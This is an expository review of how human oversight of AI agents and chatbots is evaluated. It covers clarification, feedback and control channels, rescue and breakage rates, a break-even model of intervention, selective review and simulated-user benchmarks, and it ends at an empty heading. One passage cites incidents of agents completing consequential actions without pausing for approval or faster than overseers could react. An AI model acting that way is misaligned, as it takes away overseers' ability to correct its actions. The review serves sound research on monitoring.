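# Human oversight in the evaluation of AI agents and chatbots: what feedback and intervention change

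## What counts as human oversight, and how its effect is measured

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person observes the system and can change what it does. Examples include a traveller who corrects an airline's booking assistant and a clinician who reads a chatbot's messages to patients and can take over the conversation. Most benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare AI systems, leave such people out. The system receives an instruction and works alone, and a program scores the result. In ordinary use, people answer the system's questions, reject its drafts and stop it halfway, so some evaluators now test the system and the person together.

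The systems evaluated are chatbots and agents. A chatbot holds a conversation, using a language model (a neural network trained on large amounts of text) to produce its replies. An agent uses the same sort of model to carry out a task over several steps, with tools or by changing files, records or web pages. A run is one attempt at a task, from the instruction to the end. An agent's mistakes tend to do more harm. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that an error in a dialogue often remains just text, while the same error in live software can delete a file or leak a secret.

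### Three channels of human input

*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that work with people, sorts human input into three channels. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move a reservation to the cheapest flight on the following day. Clarification supplies missing information or resolves ambiguity before the agent commits to a step, as when the agent asks which cabin the customer wants and the customer says economy. Feedback judges or corrects something the agent has produced, as when the agent proposes two connecting flights and the customer objects that one leaves from the wrong airport. Control approves, vetoes, replaces or takes over an action, as when the agent asks permission to change the booking and the customer grants it.

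A remark's channel (control, feedback or clarification) depends on more than its wording. "Do not send that message" is control if it blocks a message the agent is about to send, while a complaint that the draft sounds too informal is feedback. Asking a customer which account to use is clarification, but asking the customer to log in is control because the customer then carries out the action. Wu and colleagues test for control first, then for feedback, and classify anything else as clarification.

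### Who intervenes, and when

Either the human or the agent can start an intervention, and who does so can greatly affect how many tasks the agent completes. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark of professional software such as AutoCAD and Photoshop, tested both arrangements in the code editor VSCode. In one, an expert watched the agent and took over when it went wrong. In the other, the expert acted only when the agent used a command to request help. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 26.7% of the multi-step tasks alone, 73.3% with an expert who could take over, and 33.3% when it had to ask for help, which it did only 0.3 times per task on average. The percentages are consistent with as few as fifteen tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between the two arrangements is wide.

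People can also intervene at different times. Before a run, a person can write fuller instructions or withhold permissions. During the run, they can answer questions, correct the agent or veto an action, and afterwards they can inspect the result and send it back. Between versions of the system, engineers can also change the model, its tools or its instructions. Chen and colleagues divide an agent's life into creation, deployment, operation and maintenance, and they distinguish the stage at which a failure appears from the stage that made it possible. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong file in operation may have received too broad a permission at deployment. Narrowing that permission would prevent later deletions as well as the one that a veto would stop.

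People can steer an agent without interrupting its work. In *MLE Agents* (2026), engineers supervised an agent that ran machine-learning experiments for recommendation software without waiting for human input. When an early version failed eight times in a row at tuning one part of the training procedure, the engineers redirected it towards a different kind of experiment and listed failed directions in a file that the agent read. They also changed its objective after finding that the old one rewarded trivially easy predictions. Each change took effect on the next round while the agent kept running.

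In human-on-the-loop oversight, a person monitors automated work and steps in when needed, whereas in human-in-the-loop oversight the person takes part in each decision. Monitoring saves time, but *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) cites older research on automation which found that people who only watch lose track of the situation and intervene less well when they are needed.

Wu and colleagues also adopt a five-level scale of human agency, which ranks arrangements by how much of the work and authority the person keeps.

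| Level | Name | The person's part | In the rebooking task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Full automation | None during the run | The agent changes the booking by itself |
| A2 | Minimal human input | Input at a few key points | The customer confirms only the final change |
| A3 | Equal partnership | Repeated exchange with the agent | The customer names the cabin, comments on the proposed flights and authorises the change |
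| A4 | Agent-assisted | Leads, with the agent's help | The customer volunteers the cabin and airport before the agent asks |
| A5 | Human-driven | Continuous involvement and final say | The customer picks the flights and the agent fills in the forms |

The names of the levels suggest more human involvement than the experiments tested. In the comparison of levels, the person at A3 mostly spoke when the agent asked, and A4 added one prepared message at a fixed turn. Results at A4 therefore apply to that kind of message and are weak evidence about human leadership in general.

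### The measures

Every measure of success below compares runs on the same set of tasks.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Autonomous baseline | tasks the system completes alone ÷ all tasks |
| Uplift | success rate with the human − autonomous baseline |
| Rescue rate | tasks that fail alone but succeed with the human ÷ tasks that fail alone |
| Breakage | number of tasks that succeed alone but fail with the human; as a rate, ÷ tasks that succeed alone |
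| Safety rate | tasks in which no protected action runs without prior approval ÷ all tasks that call for such approval |
| Share of human steps | steps the human contributes ÷ steps all participants contribute |
| Cost | prompts or other interventions per task; human minutes per task |

Here, "uplift" means what the system gains from the person. In AI evaluation, the word most often means a change in what people can do once they have access to AI, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026).

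Results from Wu and colleagues illustrate the first four measures. They gave GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, 30 research tasks, with a second language model playing the human. Their percentages work out to 4 tasks completed alone and 20 with the simulated human, an uplift of 53 percentage points. Of the 26 tasks that failed alone, 17 succeeded with help, a rescue rate of 65.4%. Since only 20 tasks succeeded with help, one of the 4 that the model had completed alone must have failed with help.

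On their 31 airline tasks, by contrast, GPT-4.1 completed 5 alone and 3 with the simulated human. With the human, it completed 2 of the 26 tasks it had failed alone, which is its rescue rate, but failed 4 of the 5 it had completed. Uplift depends on rescued tasks minus broken ones, so reporting the rescue rate without breakage would have made this loss look like a gain.

Wu and colleagues compute the safety rate from a list of protected actions and a log of approvals. An agent working alone cannot ask for approval, so any protected action it takes counts as unsafe, however sensible. Some of the improvement over the autonomous baseline therefore comes from how the rate is defined. The rate also does not measure the quality of the approvals. If the agent always asks, the score will be perfect even if the person approves every request without reading it.

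The share of human steps is only a rough measure of how busy the person was, because a one-word answer counts the same as a page of corrections. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model also from 2025, completed none of the bargaining tasks in the same benchmark, even though its human share on them was 93.7%. Time is a more informative measure if the study counts all the relevant time. The experts who took over from GPT-5 in *ProSoftArena* intervened 2.9 times per multi-step task and spent 47.5 seconds operating the software. That figure leaves out the time they spent watching, which an employer would also have to pay for.

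### System alone, human alone, both together

A full study tests the system alone, the human alone, and the two together. Comparing the system alone with the pair shows what the human adds. Comparing the human alone with the pair shows what the system adds, which is what "uplift" usually means. Comparing the system alone with the human alone shows which should do the job if only one can, and the better of the two is the baseline the pair has to beat. For example, if a system succeeds on 70% of tasks, a person on 90%, and the pair on 80%, oversight has improved on the system's result by ten percentage points, but the person would have done better alone.

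Studies often omit a condition in which the human works alone, and the omission matters most when the person can take over. In the *ProSoftArena* intervention test, the weaker model, Qwen2.5-VL, rose from 6.7% to 66.7% success on the multi-step tasks when an expert could step in, with 62.4 seconds of human operation per task. Experts working alone averaged 83.1 seconds on tasks of that level across the whole benchmark. The two times are not strictly comparable, since the intervention test used one application and the average covers thirteen, but they suggest that the expert may have been doing much of the work. Experts had also completed each task themselves while checking the scoring scripts, so the pair's 66.7% success rate falls short of what an expert had already shown to be possible.

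### Supplying information and supplying judgement

In the rebooking example, the customer first asked for the cheapest flight on the next day but didn't specify a cabin. The agent working alone kept the original business-class cabin and failed. With a human present, it asked which cabin the customer wanted, was told "economy", and passed. This counts as a rescue, but the customer only supplied a fact that the task required and the agent lacked, which took no judgement. If the agent had instead proposed a flight on the wrong day and the customer had noticed, the rescue rate would have risen by the same amount, even though only then would a person have caught an agent's error.

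Wu and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They left the airline, retail and telecom tasks out of their comparison of agency levels because the user in those tasks has key information, and instead used coding and research tasks, where the agent has the specification or goal from the start. But the language models that reviewed the scenarios were instructed to exclude any that an agent with the same information, tools and permissions could complete identically without a person. That is reasonable in a benchmark about collaboration, but it means the uplift was measured on tasks chosen because a human mattered to them, and it should not serve as an estimate for ordinary work.

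To separate the effect of human judgement from the effect of the facts a person supplies, evaluators can add a baseline in which the agent receives the missing facts in writing at the start and then works alone. If they also exclude tasks in which the person only grants a permission, the remaining gain over this baseline is a much better measure of human judgement.

### The rerun problem

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so an agent that fails a task may complete it on a second try without help. If a person joins for the second try, a success that would have happened anyway is attributed to that person's involvement.

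Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how large this effect can be. They collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a benchmark of 500 software repairs, with ten runs per task in each configuration. One agent, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average single try, 52.9% at least once in five tries, and 15.5% on all five. With no human involved, the rescue rate over four extra tries is therefore (52.9 − 34.4) ÷ (100 − 34.4), or about 28% of the tasks that fail on the first try. The rate for a single extra try is lower but still at least 7%, because each further try adds no more than the one before it, so the second must contribute at least a quarter of the 18.5-point gain.

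GPT-4.1's rescue rate on the airline tasks was 7.7%. The agents and tasks differ, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale, but rerunning alone could produce a rate that small. Rerunning is much less likely to explain the 65.4% on the research tasks.

Wu and colleagues ran each task once at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always picks its most likely next token (a word or piece of a word). Runs at this setting can still differ because of small numerical differences in the computation. Bjarnason and colleagues found two runs at temperature 0 that produced the same first 93 tokens and then diverged by a phrase. One run searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the fault.

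Newer agents also vary from run to run. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran three times on operations-research tasks, and the share of tasks it solved at least once was 15 to 19 percentage points above its single-run average. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run of a task and 0.10 on another run of the same task.

To correct for this, evaluators can rerun the failed tasks without the human, giving the agent as many attempts as it had with the human, and subtract the resulting rescue rate from the reported one. Breakage needs the same correction because some first successes were luck. Uplift avoids this bias because it is measured over all tasks, not just the failures, but it is still noisy. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, detecting a true difference of two points takes about nine runs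 of the benchmark per condition, and detecting a difference of one point takes 36.

Randomising the intervention itself is another way to avoid the problem. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) had an agent serve simulated customers of an online shop. Each tool call the agent proposed (a request to look up or change a record) had an equal chance of going to a reviewer or straight to execution. Because the assignment was random, luck does not systematically favour either group. The difference in final success between reviewed and unreviewed calls, adjusted for what had happened before, estimates the effect of one review at that point.

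The same runs support three estimates: the effect of one review when later reviews are still assigned at random, its effect when there are no later reviews, and the gain from always reviewing one type of call compared with never reviewing any. The last two need extra statistical assumptions. With Claude Haiku 5.5 as the agent, reviewing look-ups had an average effect close to zero, but reviewing look-ups of account details helped. The reviewer was another language model, GPT-6 Luna, so these results identify calls where a competent check helps, but they don't test whether a busy person would check as well.

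### What each kind of study can establish

A mathematical model of intervention can be used to work out the consequences of given rates of error and correction, and can show that a plausible policy must do worse than an alternative, but the rates themselves have to come from other evidence. In simulations, a language model plays the human, so researchers can repeat a task under many arrangements and change one thing at a time. The results apply to people only to the extent that the simulated user behaves like a real one.

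Laboratory experiments have real people review work containing errors that the experimenter planted or already knows about. They can measure how often people miss an error or "correct" something that was right, but the sessions are usually short and less is at stake than at work. Clinical trials assign patients at random and measure their health, which is the outcome that matters in care. But if every patient in the treated group receives both the chatbot and the supervising clinician, researchers cannot separate the clinician's effect from the chatbot's. Observational studies of agents in use record how often people approve, interrupt or take over when their own work is at risk. These studies seldom include a comparison run without intervention, so researchers have to infer its effect.

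## When intervention raises success and when it lowers it

An overseer can repair runs that would have failed, but can also spoil runs that would have succeeded. Which effect is larger depends on the overseer's judgement and how often the agent fails. A small model with invented numbers shows how these two factors combine.

### The model and its break-even point

Suppose that each run would either fail or succeed without help, and that the overseer intervenes at most once.

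| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of runs that fail without oversight | 0.30 or 0.05 |
| d | Chance that the overseer intervenes in a failing run | 0.4 |
| r | Chance that this intervention repairs the run | 0.8 |
| f | Chance that the overseer intervenes in a run that would have succeeded | 0.1 |
| b | Chance that this intervention ruins the run | 0.5 |

A run that would have succeeded still does so unless the overseer steps in and ruins it. Such runs contribute (1 − p)(1 − fb) to the success rate. A failing run ends well only if the overseer steps in and the repair works, which adds pdr. Together:

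success with oversight = (1 − p)(1 − fb) + pdr

Without oversight the success rate is 1 − p, so the uplift is pdr − (1 − p)fb. Here dr is the rescue rate and fb is the breakage rate. The uplift is positive only if

p > fb ÷ (fb + dr)

With the example values, fb is 0.05 and dr is 0.32, so the break-even failure rate is about 13.5%. The table shows the same overseer applied to 2,000 runs of a weaker and a stronger agent.

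| | Agent fails 30% of runs | Agent fails 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Successes without oversight | 1,400 (70%) | 1,900 (95%) |
| Failing runs repaired | 192 | 32 |
| Good runs ruined | 70 | 95 |
| Successes with oversight | 1,522 (76.1%) | 1,837 (91.9%) |

### What changes as agents improve

When an agent fails less often, the overseer has fewer failing runs to rescue and more good runs to spoil. With the weaker agent in the table, 37% of the overseer's interventions fall on runs that were going well, compared with 83% with the stronger agent. If the agent failed only 1% of the time and the other rates stayed the same, intervening in more than about one good run in 155 would lower the overall success rate.

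Another option is to intervene more gently, which is less risky than replacing the agent's action outright. If the overseer asks a question or pauses the run, and the agent can then carry on as before, b is close to zero, so oversight takes time but loses hardly any successes.

But the other rates will probably change as the agent improves. The remaining failures may be harder to notice, which lowers d. People who have watched many good runs may stop looking closely, which lowers both d and f. A stronger agent may also recover from a bad correction, which lowers b. The break-even point therefore has to be estimated for each agent and overseer. Intervention can lower success even when an agent usually fails. GPT-4.1 failed 84% of its airline tasks alone, but its rescue and breakage rates with the simulated customer put the break-even failure rate at 91%.

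In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measured the effect of a single intervention. They recorded agents doing back-office work for a simulated online shop, restored a run to the moment before a chosen action, substituted a supervisor's action and let the agent continue five times. They also restarted the run five times with the agent's original action and subtracted that success rate from the rate with the supervisor's action, to avoid crediting the supervisor for successes due to chance. Live supervisors saw 62 runs that had failed and 25 that had succeeded, without knowing which were which, and could intervene once in each.

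The supervisors were language models, so the results are weak evidence about human oversight, but they distinguish the skill of finding a repair from that of choosing when to intervene. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at finding repairs in runs already known to have failed, but it was the weakest of five supervisors at intervening live, possibly because it chose the wrong moments. Failures made up 71% of the live test, so needless interventions mattered less there than they would with an agent that fails 5% of the time.

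### What the model leaves out

The model gives every success and failure equal weight. If a ruined run only has to be repeated, while an unrepaired failure sends money to the wrong account and costs ten times as much, then repairs should count ten times as much. This lowers the break-even failure rate from 13.5% to about 1.5%, and the overseer who lowered the stronger agent's success rate becomes worth having. Weighting can also raise the break-even rate, if a mistaken intervention could do serious damage.

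It also assumes that the overseer has a chance to act. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of reported incidents, includes cases in which agents completed consequential actions without pausing for approval, or faster than anyone could reasonably react. In those cases d is zero, however attentive the overseer is. Inspecting the result afterwards may be too late, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that it doesn't reliably reveal errors. Requiring approval before each irreversible action gives the overseer a chance to intervene, but doesn't ensure that they will judge the action correctly.

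Some reasons for oversight have little to do with the success rate. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) cites Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts fully automated decisions that have legal effects on a person. Lawmakers want somebody to answer for such decisions and protect the people affected. An organisation may accept a slightly lower success rate in return for this accountability and protection, but it should do so knowingly.

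Finally, the model treats every intervention as a correction, but some only supply a missing fact, such as which cabin the customer wants in the rebooking example. A more capable agent would still lack that fact, so these failures need not become rarer as agents improve. The prediction that oversight loses its value therefore applies much more to feedback and control than to clarification.

### What pooled experiments show

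The best evidence on whether people improve an AI's decisions comes from experiments that tested the AI alone, the human alone and both together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the experiments used older kinds of AI that classified or predicted, and in more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

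The results are given as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. On average, human-AI combinations scored 0.64 higher than humans alone but 0.23 lower than the better of the human and the AI. The combination beat both by 0.46 when the human alone was better than the AI, but adding the human lowered performance by 0.54 when the AI alone was better.

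This split fits the model, but relative skill is not the AI's failure rate. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that kept the AI's accuracy at 73% across tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and people with the AI scored 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81% and people with the AI scored 90%. The AI failed equally often in both tasks, so the difference came from what people did with its answers. To score 17 points above the AI on the birds, they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. To score four points below it on the reviews, they must have replaced at least 5% of its correct answers with wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

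An experiment on lie detection comes closer to testing what happens as the AI improves. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who saw predictions from a model with 90% accuracy reached only 76%, so they must have overturned at least 14 of every 90 correct predictions. People who saw a much weaker model's predictions reached 57%, which was not a significant improvement on that model. Intervention did not reliably help with either model because people are generally poor at detecting lies.

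The same pattern appears with generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

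AI agents searched for the papers, judged whether they qualified and extracted the numbers. People checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors have probably slipped through. The comparison with the better performer is also biased. When the human and the AI are about equally good, the one with the higher measured score tends to be the luckier one, which makes the combination look slightly worse. Results also varied greatly between experiments, so the average cannot predict how a particular reviewer will do with a particular agent.

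In the newer analysis, experiments that gave people and AI different parts of a task had better results than those that didn't. This suggests that dividing the work could improve the combination, but the comparison was between different experiments, which may have differed in other ways too.

### A monitor who corrects the wrong cases

Sele and Chugunova tested human monitoring in an online experiment with 292 participants, just over half of them students at ETH Zurich. Each participant predicted how 20 American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test, using short profiles with details such as family background and favourite subject. Participants could take their estimates from a statistical model or from another person, and knew that the two were about equally accurate. One group had to submit the estimate unchanged, while the other could adjust it.

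People chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they had to accept its estimates, and seven percentage points more often when they could adjust them. Letting people adjust the estimates also made the predictions worse, raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles, a small but statistically significant difference.

The monitors changed 63% of the estimates, but they chose poorly which ones to change. Sele and Chugunova classed the least accurate quarter of estimates, those at least 26 percentiles off, as large errors. Monitors adjusted 60% of these and 64% of the rest, and they made smaller adjustments to the large errors. If large errors count as failures, f was higher than d. With these two rates and the model's invented values for r and b, the break-even failure rate is 40%, well above the 25% of estimates that were large errors.

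This result may be due as much to the task as to the monitors. They saw the same profile as the algorithm and got no feedback on their accuracy. A student who did far better than the profile suggested would have looked like any other student with that profile, so the monitors may have had no information that revealed the largest errors. A monitor with better information or more expertise could do better. Confidence is a poor guide to whether a monitor has that advantage. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing coding agents were about equally confident across tasks, although their detection of defects varied widely.

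Higher uptake could offset lower accuracy if people would otherwise rely on something worse. It couldn't in this experiment because the alternative was equally accurate. In another setting, if monitoring led people to use the algorithm in seven more decisions out of a hundred but added 0.6 percentiles to the average error, the algorithm would have to be about 8.6 percentiles more accurate than the alternative to offset the added error. That would be a very large advantage if typical errors were around 17 percentiles.

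### Limiting what the person can change

One way to reduce the harm from bad interventions is to let the person choose only among actions the AI rates highly. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tried this with 1,600 people who each played ten rounds of a game about fighting a wildfire in a forest of 100 tiles, laid out as a grid. At each step the player put out the fire on one tile, and the other fires could then spread.

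An AI agent scored every burning tile from 0 to 1, and the system offered the player only the tiles whose scores were within a set distance of the best score. The system also added a small random boost to the other tiles' scores, which made it easier to search for the best distance. At a distance of zero, the player could do little except carry out the agent's choice, while at a distance of one, the player could choose any burning tile, effectively without the agent's help. The best results came at a distance of about 0.1.

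The agent alone did much better than people alone, and the pooled experiments found losses in that situation. Here, though, people with the narrowed choice beat unaided people by 29.65% and the agent alone by 2.31%. The score depended on how many tiles caught fire, so the 2.31% gain means roughly 2% fewer tiles burned.

In the model's terms, narrowing keeps fb small, because a player who wrongly rejects the agent's first choice can only pick an action that the agent considered nearly as good. The player can still help when the agent has badly ranked several actions with similar scores, but can't choose the right action if the agent rates it very low. The method therefore offers little protection against an agent that is confidently wrong, which is often the reason people want an overseer.

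The 2.31% gain also calls for some caution because Straitouri and colleagues picked the best distance using results from the same games, which tends to exaggerate a small gain, although several other distances also beat the agent. They also call the game a toy task. Still, the result shows that a person can improve on a stronger AI's results when the system restricts how that person can intervene.

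### Sending only uncertain cases to a person

Under selective review, the agent handles the cases it is likely to get right and a person reviews the rest. The aim is to raise d while keeping f low. Selective review requires a signal that separates likely failures from likely successes, such as the agent's stated confidence.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, asked how much review different agents would need. READY is a procedure from the company Scale AI for deciding whether an agent is reliable enough to use under a given review policy. They applied it to 16 agents and 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave an answer and a confidence. The policy accepted answers above a confidence threshold and sent the others to a clinician. If c is the share accepted,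 a the success rate among those, and h the reviewer's success rate on the others, then

reliability = ca + (1 − c)h

The reliability target was 76%. Chatrath and colleagues chose each agent's threshold on half of the cases, aiming five points above the target to leave a margin for error, and tested it on the other half. An agent passed if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability reached the target.

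| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to a person | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer success rate that would still pass | 80.5% | 67.7% |

The two agents are only 0.3 points apart in accuracy, but GPT-5.4 needs about a third more review because its confidence is worse at separating successes from failures. On a measure of this separation, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, GPT-5.4 scored 0.601 and Sonnet 5 scored 0.681. Based on the formula, about 84% of the Sonnet 5 answers the policy accepted were right, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

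The amount of review is a rough measure because the policy can only set thresholds at confidence levels that an agent uses. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five levels, and no threshold short of reviewing every case met the target. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was more informative. But 61.9% of Qwen's cases needed review, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's, because the nearest usable threshold for Qwen overshot the target by 11 points.

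The larger weakness is that no clinician reviewed the cases for this calculation. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that review would succeed 90% of the time, even on the cases that the agents found hardest. This assumption also explains why every agent needed review in more than 90% of cases once the target reached 85%. With the five-point margin, the policy then required 90% success, the same rate assumed for review.

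Results from real reviewers give reason to doubt that such a high figure holds in general. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected answers to questions on general knowledge, science, long documents and deception from more than 420 people recruited online. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered 68.9% of the questions correctly on its own. Sending its uncertain answers to people raised the total to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect choice of when to use the human answer would have added less than nine percentage points.

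On the questions where the model was least confident, people working alone got 28.4% right, while the model got 37.7%. Showing people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised their score to 38.3%, mainly because they adopted its correct suggestions. Their improvement was not statistically significant on questions the model got wrong.

READY's assumption may still hold for its own task, because clinicians reading patient records should do better than online volunteers answering difficult science questions. But these figures show why the formula should use reviewers' accuracy on the agent's low-confidence cases rather than their average accuracy. An organisation can measure this by testing its reviewers on a sample of those cases for which it already knows the answers.

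## Benchmarks in which a language model plays the human

Testing human reviewers on every new agent takes time and money, so many evaluators have a second language model, the simulated user, play the human. Wu and colleagues mention two early examples from 2024. MINT tested how agents used tools over several turns while a simulated user gave feedback in plain language. Collaborative Gym put the user and the agent in a shared workspace where either could act without waiting for a turn. Wu and colleagues went further by varying how much the user takes part in the same task.

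### How a paired test works

Each task runs at least twice from the same starting point. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, the main comparison works like this:

1. The evaluators fix the starting state, such as a database of flight bookings, along with the agent's tools and the conditions for success.
2. They write a private brief for the simulated user, with the user's goal, the facts the user knows, and rules about what to reveal and what to reject.
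3. In the first run, the agent gets the task and its ordinary tools. Its instructions don't mention anyone who could help.
4. For the second run, the software restores the starting state and gives the agent three more tools, for requesting clarification, feedback or control.
5. When the agent uses one of these tools, the software pauses the run, sends the request to the simulated user, adds the reply to the agent's memory and lets the agent continue.
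6. The same checks score both runs, and the evaluators compare the results task by task.

In the second run, the agent also gets instructions on how to work with people, so the comparison measures the effect of the whole setup, not just the user's replies.

### Building and judging the tasks

Wu and colleagues started with 2,749 tasks from two earlier benchmarks. They removed near-duplicates and tasks they couldn't score reliably, and favoured those with more scope for interaction, which left 301. Four language-model judges then assessed how each task could give a person a real role, for example by moving a fact from the agent's instructions to the user's brief or by requiring the user's permission for an action. The final set has 397 tasks: 115 in coding, 100 in telecom support, 94 in retail, 31 in airline bookings, 30 in research planning and 27 in bargaining.

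A run passes only if it meets every condition for success. Programs check what they can, such as the final state of a database. For other results, such as a research proposal, GPT-4.1 reads the transcript and marks each written criterion as met or not met.

Four people reviewed a sample of 79 scenarios, with three reviewers for each, and 91% of the scenarios passed. The reviewers checked whether the scenarios were realistic, consistent and possible to score, but not whether GPT-4.1 judged the runs correctly. Wu and colleagues planned a human check of 600 judged items but reported no results. GPT-4.1 also played the user and was one of the five agents, so a weakness in that model could affect all three roles.

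### Rescues and breakages

The share of tasks passed rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points across the five agents when a simulated user responded to their requests. On the 35 tasks built around an action that needs authorisation, the safety rate rose by 26.9 points, though part of that gain comes from how the rate is defined.

These averages combine rescued tasks with broken ones, but the published percentages contain enough information to separate them. Take GPT-4.1 on the 115 coding tasks. It passed 39.1% alone, which is 45 tasks, and failed the other 70. With the user, it rescued 34.3% of those failures, or 24 tasks. If it had also kept its 45 earlier passes, it would have reached 69. It actually passed 52.2%, or 60 tasks, so nine earlier passes must have turned into failures:

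45 + 24 − 9 = 60

The uplift is (24 − 9) ÷ 115, or 13.0 percentage points, and the breakage rate is 9 ÷ 45, or 20%. With the same rescue and breakage rates, an agent that failed fewer than about 37% of the tasks when working alone would have done worse with the user.

The same calculation for every agent and domain gives these totals out of 397 tasks:

| Agent | Passed alone | Rescued | Broken | Passed with the user | Uplift (points) |
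|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90 | 73 | 22 | 141 | +12.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 56 | 80 | 26 | 110 | +13.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69 | 69 | 19 | 119 | +12.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 73 | 55 | 38 | 90 | +4.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | −0.3 |

Overall there were about two breakages for every five rescues. Each task ran only once in each condition, so chance explains some of both. An average uplift can hide changes in which tasks a model passes. On the research tasks, DeepSeek-V3 passed six of 30 alone and six with the user, an uplift of zero, but it passed no task in both conditions.

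GPT-4.1's results ranged from a gain of 53.3 points on research to a loss of 6.5 on airline bookings. The published average for each agent gives all six domains equal weight, so the 30 research tasks count as much as the 115 coding tasks. GPT-4.1's average gain is 16.9 points with this weighting and 12.8 when every task counts equally.

In the retail, telecom and airline tasks, the autonomous baseline is at a disadvantage because it lacks information that only the user has. GPT-4.1-mini's retail score rose from 10.6% to 39.4% with the user, but the baseline agent couldn't ask the customer anything. Coding has less of this problem, and Claude Sonnet 4 still went from 30 passes to 60 with the user, so the gains don't come entirely from learning facts the baseline lacked.

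### Why some agents gained little

Some agents made little use of the help available. Claude Sonnet 4 passed none of the research tasks, with or without the user. It delivered a proposal in 87% of them, but the user contributed only 10.9% of the steps, the lowest share for any agent in any domain. Wu and colleagues conclude that it settled for its own draft too early. But the user's share of the steps can't fully explain the results. The user contributed 16.9% of the steps with DeepSeek-V3, which gained nothing on research, and 18.7% with GPT-4.1-mini, which gained 33 points.

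Another weakness is failing to act on feedback. GPT-4.1 used only about 20% of the user's feedback on coding tasks and 54% on research tasks, according to a judge that checked up to five of the agent's next steps. On coding, the judge gave GPT-4.1's clarifying questions 0.99 out of 1 for being precise and necessary, but its requests for permission scored only 0.15, which means most of them concerned routine actions.

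Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, interacted often with the user but rarely completed the tasks. On coding tasks, the user took 41.4% of the steps, yet the agent produced something that could count as an answer in only 35.7% of runs. It passed two of the 115 tasks in each condition.

### Help that the agent did not request

Wu and colleagues also tested one agent, GPT-4.1, at level A4, where a more active user volunteers one prepared message. The agent's coding passes rose from 60 to 73 and its research passes from 20 to 21.

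Twenty-seven tasks succeeded with the active user but failed with the user who only responded, and 13 did the reverse. On coding tasks the split was 19 to 6, which is reasonable evidence that the active user helped. On research tasks it was 8 to 7, a difference that could easily come from ordinary variation between runs.

A language model reviewed the 13 broken tasks and attributed seven to messages that came too early and six to messages that were redundant or distracting. It could also have attributed tasks to an unrelated failure by the agent but never did. That is hard to believe when each task ran only once, so the review probably overstates the harm the messages caused.

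### Matching the help to the problem

The tasks cover six reasons an agent might need a person. Wu and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 with each of three channels of help separately, then with all three together. The table gives the percentage of GPT-4.1's failures that the user rescued, except in the authorisation row, which gives the safety rate.

| Why the agent needs a person | Clarification only | Feedback only | Control only | All three |
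|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user knows a fact the agent lacks | 48 | 44 | 33 | 44 |
| The user has an unstated requirement | 29 | 17 | 21 | 21 |
| An action needs authorisation | 51 | 54 | 100 | 97 |
| Several people hold different information or authority | 18 | 35 | 15 | 24 |
| The work needs repeated checking | 14 | 31 | 17 | 24 |
| The user changes the goal midway | 22 | 33 | 11 | 44 |

Clarification suits unstated requirements, which are best resolved before the agent commits to a course of action. Feedback works better when the agent has to reconcile several people's wishes or revise a draft. Authorisation requires the power to approve or block an action, and discussing the action is not enough.

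All three channels together did worse than the best single channel in five of the six rows. Wu and colleagues suggest that extra channels can add redundant or badly timed exchanges, but some of the gaps are probably noise. The figures in the last row are all multiples of one ninth, so they may come from as few as nine tasks. Oddly, control alone fixed a third of the failures in which the agent lacked a fact. Either the user revealed the fact while changing an action, or the agent would have passed many of those tasks on a second try anyway.

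### Changing the simulated person

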